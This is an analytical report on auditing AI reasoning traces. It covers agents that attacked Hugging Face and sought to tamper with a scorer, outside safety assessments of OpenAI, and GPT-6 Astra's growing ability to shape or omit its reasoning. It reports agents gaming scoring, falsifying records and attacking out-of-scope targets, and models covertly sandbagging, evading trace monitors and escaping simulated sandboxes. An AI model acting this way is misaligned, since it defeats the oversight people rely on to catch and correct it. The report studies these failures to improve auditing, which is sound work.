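Many of the agents had received impossible tasks by mistake. Within hours of setting up the message board, they worked out how to calculate the answer that OpenAI's scorer would have accepted for any task. They kept looking for other methods because they wrongly believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. Without the reasoning and messages, it would be hard to explain why agents that already had the right answers went on to attack another company.

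The traces also showed that agents recognised the attack as outside their assigned tasks and joined anyway, largely to help the others. At least one agent refused and called the activity malicious in its reasoning, in a passage quoted in a reader's comment on the report's LessWrong copy, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*. A log of actions alone might not distinguish that agent from one that never noticed the attack.

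Another agent prepared a script that would tamper with the scoring and report back to the others, then deleted it minutes before finishing. The agent had written that the script had less than a 5% chance of helping and perhaps more than a 20% chance of ruining its own result, which suggests it deleted the script because of the risk rather than second thoughts about cheating.

Some agents also falsified records of their actions in small tests, but they showed no sign of falsifying their reasoning, apparently because they assumed the scorer wouldn't read it. An agent that expected auditors to read its reasoning might be less frank. In this case, the researchers could at least compare the agents' private reasoning with their messages to one another and their later actions.

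### What the researchers could publish

OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from the report. The researchers' private version contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts of reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, citing intellectual property, so the researchers paraphrased some of the others in curly brackets. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model. It commented on drafts, and the researchers made corrections and changes to emphasis and tone.

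The report states at the top that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions. Readers can't verify this, but they know the researchers were free to say that OpenAI had removed something important.

METR and Redwood had weaker rights in a separate review of OpenAI's monitoring system, which ran from 21 July to 11 August. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received 61 pages of findings and the public got a broad summary. The evaluators couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

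OpenAI also chose the dates that the Hugging Face investigation covered. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that METR and Redwood examined 7 to 13 July, whereas OpenAI's own report covers the whole incident. METR gives the agreed period as 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the transcripts came from its last week. The agents compromised more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. Redwood's chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, said in an article carried by The Indian Express that these later compromises were probably more important for judging how serious the incident was.

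### The November assessments

On 16 November, OpenAI announced longer assessments by four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as promising "deep access" to internal models and systems. Each organisation has a different task:

- *Apollo Research* will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
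- *METR* will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors missed.
- *Transluce* will assess the quality and coverage of OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception and manipulation.
- *Goodfire* will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

Apollo's agreement is the most detailed on what outsiders may learn and repeat. Six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months and assess four claims: that training didn't encourage models to subvert oversight, that strong tests don't provoke subversion, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that any reasoning behind subversion would be detectable. The last claim depends directly on traces. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo will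 receive results from reinforcement learning runs, including reasoning traces where available, and will be able to query intermediate versions of models.

OpenAI can withhold material if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or exposes intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable. But a document can be both commercially sensitive and embarrassing, and Apollo may not be able to tell why OpenAI withheld it.

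OpenAI also selects the employees Apollo may interview, though Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors have to inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Employees therefore can't use this route to report something discreetly.

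Apollo can't publish what it learns in these conversations unless it establishes the fact independently or OpenAI provides a formal *attestation*, which here means a statement by the company, not the signed hardware report that an enclave produces. For example, if an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week and Apollo can't confirm this from the monitor's records, it has to ask OpenAI to attest to it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

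Apollo will publish two reports, one on training incentives and one on tests, internal use and detectability. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes Apollo's terms, which let Apollo explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them. A reader might therefore learn that Apollo doubts a claim and that the main evidence was redacted, but not what that evidence was.

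According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will have six weeks from early December with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read raw traces and many transcripts from earlier training and tests, but they can't publish any results about internal-only models. That rule would have prevented the July investigators from publishing their findings about the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack.

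Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also take disputes over access or redactions to the committee. It will report publicly which requests for further access OpenAI declined.

### Contract and technology

Most of these protections consist of promises. Sorting them by the five parts of structured transparency gives the following picture:

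| Part | How the assessments handle it | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Input privacy: who sees the data | Assessors read traces, but on site and on OpenAI's devices | Control of the devices; contract for what people remember |
| Output privacy: what the results reveal | OpenAI can request redactions, and some results are off limits | Contract |
| Input verification: whether the data is right | OpenAI vouches for records, and assessors compare them with others | Contract and the assessors' own checks |
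| Output verification: whether the conclusions follow | Assessors can explain the effect of redactions, and a board committee gets Transluce's full findings | Contract |
| Flow governance: who can change the rules | OpenAI decides on further access, and Transluce can appeal | Contract |

Technology helps most with input privacy, but protects it only partially. In the July and August monitoring review, OpenAI accompanied the evaluators and gave them devices that never left the building. These measures make it hard to take away a copy of a trace, but they don't stop an evaluator from remembering an unusual training method.

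The contracts also give OpenAI influence over its own assessment, because it supplies the data, chooses much of what assessors may see and reviews the results before publication. The board committee provides some check on this, but it belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, so outsiders have to trust it too.

### The promise of employee-level access

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that the company would match Anthropic's pledge to give independent evaluators access like an employee's. The November terms fall well short of that, and Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

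Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objects that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She also thinks they need to talk freely to staff, who can point out what they have missed. thezvi adds that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, and doubts that Goodfire's work differs much from ordinary contracting.

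Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators until the company dismissed him and two other safety researchers. He regards the new terms as a quiet retreat from Altman's promise. thezvi says the stated grounds for the dismissals involved improperly sharing information in an outside collaboration, and worries that the dismissals will make other employees more cautious with assessors. Even if the dismissals were justified, they would still give employees reason to say less.

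OpenAI answers that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It says assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. The Straits Times reports that AI companies also fear evaluators will take proprietary information to rivals. An evaluator who reads raw traces would be well placed to do so. OpenAI presents the assessments as supporting its commitments under September's voluntary White House accord, which asked for independent assessment of safety controls. The November arrangements could meet that commitment even if they don't meet the one Altman made.

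The assessors have practical reasons for accepting the limits. Transluce treats its six weeks as preparation for a fuller assessment in early 2027, and Apollo calls its pilot an ambitious first step. METR and Transluce have declined payment, though they accept computing resources, but they still depend on OpenAI for access. METR acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

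Critics want to remove that dependence. The LessWrong commenter wants investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as US plane crash investigators, by law if companies don't agree. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, makes a similar comparison with the nuclear and aviation industries, which also have trade secrets. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, argues that OpenAI would have less say over what an independent investigation covers. The comparison with other industries is persuasive on scope and staff selection, where OpenAI has the most control. A legal right of access would still need rules for users' private data and for dangerous details in the traces.

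It is unclear how far Anthropic has progressed with its pledge. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* describes OpenAI as apparently the first company to put the idea into practice. This is weak evidence about Anthropic, because it may have been negotiating assessments without announcing them.

### Limits that technology could relax

OpenAI could let readers verify published excerpts without releasing more text. If it had logged separate commitments to short pieces of each trace in July, it could now publish the thirty excerpts with proofs that they match those commitments. The proofs wouldn't cover METR's paraphrases. The log would also give the researchers stronger evidence than OpenAI's word that it hadn't redacted the transcripts.

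Readers also need to know whether the excerpts are typical. An enclave could count how many of the 1,300 transcripts show an agent recognising that the attack was out of scope, without OpenAI disclosing any more of the agents' reasoning.

Enclaves could also let assessors run approved searches from their own offices, which would help a team that has only six days on site. They wouldn't help with reading traces, because someone can photograph a trace once it is on a screen. A company worried about copying would probably still insist that assessors read traces in its own building.

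Much of the July investigation couldn't have been done with a list of questions agreed in advance. The word "PHASEONE" kept appearing in the messages, and the researchers at first thought it was a stage of a project. On their third visit, they learned that it was the name of an agent that had assigned work to hundreds of others. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR researchers, said they didn't understand the complex way the agents had organised themselves until the last day. A classifier written on the first day would have searched for the wrong things. An assessor who reads Slack or talks to staff may likewise learn of a problem that nobody thought to put in the agreement.

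Technical methods cannot determine which weeks an investigation covers or which employees may speak. Transluce might be able to prove that an internal-only model had failed a test without revealing anything else about it, but the contract bans publishing results about such models, including that failure.

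## GPT-6 Astra: how much an authentic trace reveals

An assessor inside OpenAI can compare a raw trace with other records, and a cryptographic proof can show that a particular model wrote it. Neither shows that the trace is faithful, meaning it gives the real reasons for what the model did. A related property, monitorability, is how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from a model's traces and actions. A trace that omits most of the model's reasoning can still be useful to a monitor if it includes, for example, a plan to delete backups.

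The best-documented case is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) both tested how reliable its traces are, and the results are worse than for earlier models.

### Hints that models used but didn't mention

Researchers had doubts about faithfulness well before Astra. In April 2025, Anthropic gave two models test questions with hints about the answers. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 39%, according to Exame. In a second experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models often wrote a false justification for the wrong answer without mentioning the hint.

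In a July 2026 ACL paper replying to this line of work, Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed that a hint can influence the steps a model writes even if the model never mentions it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test passed other measures of faithfulness. A trace that omits the hint is therefore not necessarily unfaithful. But this doesn't help an auditor much, because a classifier searching for mentions of the hint would find none in such a trace, whether or not it was faithful.

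### How well Astra controls what it writes

To hide something in its trace, a model must be able to control what it writes there. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* introduced CoT-Control, a test of this ability. Each task combines an ordinary benchmark question with an instruction about the trace, such as to avoid certain words or use only lower-case letters. Claude Sonnet 4.5 obeyed instructions to avoid certain words only 5% of the time. Across 13 models, scores ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%, according to Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests*. In March 2026, OpenAI called this limited control reassuring.

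It didn't last long. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares three of the company's models on traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens:

| Model | Traces that followed the instruction |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

OpenAI compares traces of similar length because longer ones are harder to control. In AISI's own test, the figures were higher, at 93% for Astra and 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and control also weakened considerably over long stretches of reasoning. By December, recent models still had difficulty sustaining this control over tens of thousands of words, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's latest study.

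In all these tests, the models were told what to do, and AISI gives no figure for how often models shape their traces in ordinary use. The ability still matters to an auditor because a clean trace is good evidence when a model can't control what its trace shows, even if the model had something to hide. If the model can control its trace, the auditor also has to assume that it didn't try to make it look clean.

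### Actions with little or no written reasoning

A model can also leave a plan out of its trace because it doesn't need to write one. AISI measures this with competition mathematics problems that a model must answer without writing any steps. In the system card, Astra could solve about half of the problems that would take a strong student 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI's December study puts Astra at about 40 minutes and earlier models at no more than about 6. AISI warned in September that its estimate might be too high, because Astra may have seen some of the problems in training.

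OpenAI found a more direct example in a simulated hacking task. It planted a vulnerable service that Astra wasn't supposed to touch, then told Astra to attack it, because Astra rarely did so unprompted. A monitor that read only the traces caught every successful attack. When the researchers mentioned the monitor to Astra, without asking it to hide anything, Astra wrote much less and the monitor caught substantially fewer attacks. Some successful attacks contained no reasoning text. A monitor that also saw Astra's actions still caught every successful attack.

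Models other than Astra also act without explaining their actions. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) describes AISI tests of five leading models, with 475 runs each. All five cheated, often without any reasoning about it in their traces. When a model did consider whether an action would be cheating, it sometimes took it anyway.

Customers see even less. During AISI's tests of Astra, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing from long simulated hacking sessions. A customer who receives no summary can't tell whether the model wrote nothing or the provider's system failed to summarise what it wrote.

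### Where reading the trace helped

Good evidence also supports reading traces. OpenAI tested Astra by having monitors answer questions about what the model had done, such as whether a planted hint had affected its answer. Monitors that read the traces did substantially better than those that saw only actions and final answers. Exame mentions other tests, published at ICML, in which the trace exposed problems that the actions alone didn't.

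Astra's traces were less informative than GPT-5.6 Sol's at most lengths, mainly because they were shorter and more often empty. The gap narrowed when Astra wrote more, but in two of the tests it remained even for long traces. In one of those tests, an opinion planted in a health question shifted Astra's answers, while the reasons in its traces looked independent of that opinion.

Traces can also reveal what a model knew, as they did after the Hugging Face attack. In an AISI simulation, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't say whether internet access was allowed, and in 2 of 500 when they prohibited it more explicitly. It often asked the user for permission first. In some runs it received only automated replies, recognised in its trace that they were automated, and continued.

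Monitoring actions alone isn't a safe substitute either. In AISI's December study, models tried to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked only their actions. 凤凰网科技 reports that in the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version of the model with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

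The trace matters most when the actions look innocent. A model that deliberately fails a test of dangerous skills (sandbagging) gives the same wrong answers as a model that lacks the skills. OpenAI told Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol to sandbag on multiple-choice questions, and both lowered their scores from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told them to avoid detection, a monitor reading the traces caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11% of Astra's. On coding tasks, it caught none of Astra's. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that sandbagged covertly. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports other research that points to the same weakness when the reasoning is the main clue.

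OpenAI finds some reassurance in a different test, which asked both models to solve hard mathematics problems secretly while doing a programming task. The problems normally took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens, so it had to write its reasoning somewhere. Astra solved some of them, but a monitor with access to everything always detected this. OpenAI infers that Astra can't disguise long reasoning as ordinary text, and that the danger is largely limited to misbehaviour that needs little reasoning.

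*GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, a critical review, calls that claim unjustified. The result certainly supports a narrower conclusion, because OpenAI had told the monitor to look for irrelevant mathematics, whereas a real auditor wouldn't know the subject of the hidden work. The limit also changes as models learn to solve harder problems without writing anything down.

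The overall trend is clearer than any single test. In May 2026, Jordan Taylor of AISI said that, in his personal view, AI systems that deliberately misbehaved could usually be caught, for example through their traces. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. AISI still considers monitoring useful, but sees no sign of the trend reversing by itself.

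### When the full trace made a monitor worse

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that developers commonly use one advanced model to monitor another. More text doesn't always help the monitor. AISI had GPT-6.2 Astra, a later OpenAI model, review records of a security simulation in which GPT-6 Astra had broken the rules. Exame reports that the monitor missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full traces.

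OpenAI's system card doesn't explain the decline or give the number of records. If both rates come from one set of records that the monitor judged once under each condition, there must have been at least 37 records, because no smaller number gives both percentages after rounding. With 37 records, the difference would probably not be due to chance, but its true size could be from about 12 to 53 percentage points. The two rates also don't show whether the monitor became worse at recognising violations or more lenient with every record.

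One possible explanation is that the monitor accepted Astra's written justifications. Another, raised by AISI, is that models from the same family may have similar blind spots. One way to distinguish between them would be to repeat the test with another company's model as the monitor, but OpenAI had temporarily asked AISI to process full traces only with OpenAI's models. AISI objected that this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

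OpenAI may have been worried about copying, since sending raw traces to a rival's service would give the rival access to them. That wouldn't justify excluding an open model running on AISI's own computers, which the condition also ruled out. If an auditor has to use the provider's monitor and it finds no problems, the auditor can't tell whether the traces contain none or the monitor missed them.

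This test doesn't contradict OpenAI's finding that traces usually help, because the tasks and monitors were different. But it means an auditor should measure a monitor's error rates with and without traces before relying on it. An auditor could also run both versions and investigate anything that either one flags. In AISI's test, that would have kept the miss rate at 19% or less but raised more false alarms.

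In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi writes that OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading trace monitoring in some tests. thezvi adds that monitors with access to both traces and actions can still catch some sabotage and escape attempts.

### When audit results shape training

Auditing traces can make them less informative if the developer trains against what the audit finds. Suppose an audit of 10,000 traces finds 100 in which a coding agent plans to skip a required check. The developer trains the model against this, and the next audit finds ten. The agent may be skipping fewer checks, or it may be skipping just as many and writing about it less often. If the training penalises traces that mention the plan, both changes improve the model's score equally, and writing about it less may be easier to learn.

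This can happen even if the developer doesn't score traces directly. If it trains ten versions of a model and releases the one that does best in the audit, it may be choosing the version that writes least about its misbehaviour. Repeatedly fixing whatever the auditor finds could have a similar effect, even if everyone involved means well.

OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on Astra's traces, but Astra's control over them still increased during reinforcement learning. The company is investigating why, and has found that Astra's ability to work without written reasoning increased along with its control. In earlier models, more reinforcement learning had reduced control, according to one of the researchers in a comment on Chen, McCarthy and colleagues' *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought*, an online summary of the CoT-Control study.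 The researcher also hypothesizes that some older Claude models may have scored higher because Anthropic had trained on their traces. A rule against training on traces is therefore sensible but probably not sufficient.

An auditor can test for concealment with evidence that the training didn't target. In the coding example, the auditor could count skipped checks in the action logs. If the agent skips checks as often as before training but its traces mention the plan only a tenth as often, the training has mostly hidden the problem. The auditor could also inspect the program that calculates training rewards to see whether it takes the trace as an input. This requires no access to the traces, but it would reveal only direct pressure on them.

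### What remains of the seven audit questions

The Astra results affect some of an auditor's questions much more than others.

1. *Existence.* An empty trace may now be genuine. The provider should log it explicitly, so that an auditor can distinguish it from a missing one. The share of actions with no written reasoning is also worth asking for, because those actions can't be checked through traces at all.
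2. *Integrity.* This remains useful even if the trace is misleading. After an incident, investigators can compare a false justification with what the agent did, provided nobody has edited it since.
3. *Completeness.* The record has to include actions as well as traces. In OpenAI's simulated attacks, the actions exposed everything that the traces left out.
4. *Origin.* If a proof shows that Astra wrote a trace, and the trace omits the plan behind an attack, the auditor knows that the omission came from Astra and not from the provider's editing.
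5. *Property.* Finding a plan to deceive is still a strong reason to investigate, but finding none may mean very little. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model deliberately gave a wrong answer, and the monitor never raises false alarms. If the monitor catches 99% of such cases, a clean trace lowers the chance to about 0.1%. If it catches 11%, the chance falls only to about 9%.
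6. *Frequency.* In 54,218 simulated coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI made these judgements by reading the traces, and Astra's traces are less likely to contain incriminating information. Part of the improvement could therefore be an effect of less revealing traces, although Astra also behaved better in tests that counted actions.
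7. *Faithfulness.* An auditor has to experiment on the model, for example with planted hints. This needs no customer data. But the results may not carry over to real use, because a model can change how much it reveals. When OpenAI told Astra to be less monitorable, its monitor caught fewer cases of cheating, and telling it to be more monitorable didn't help.
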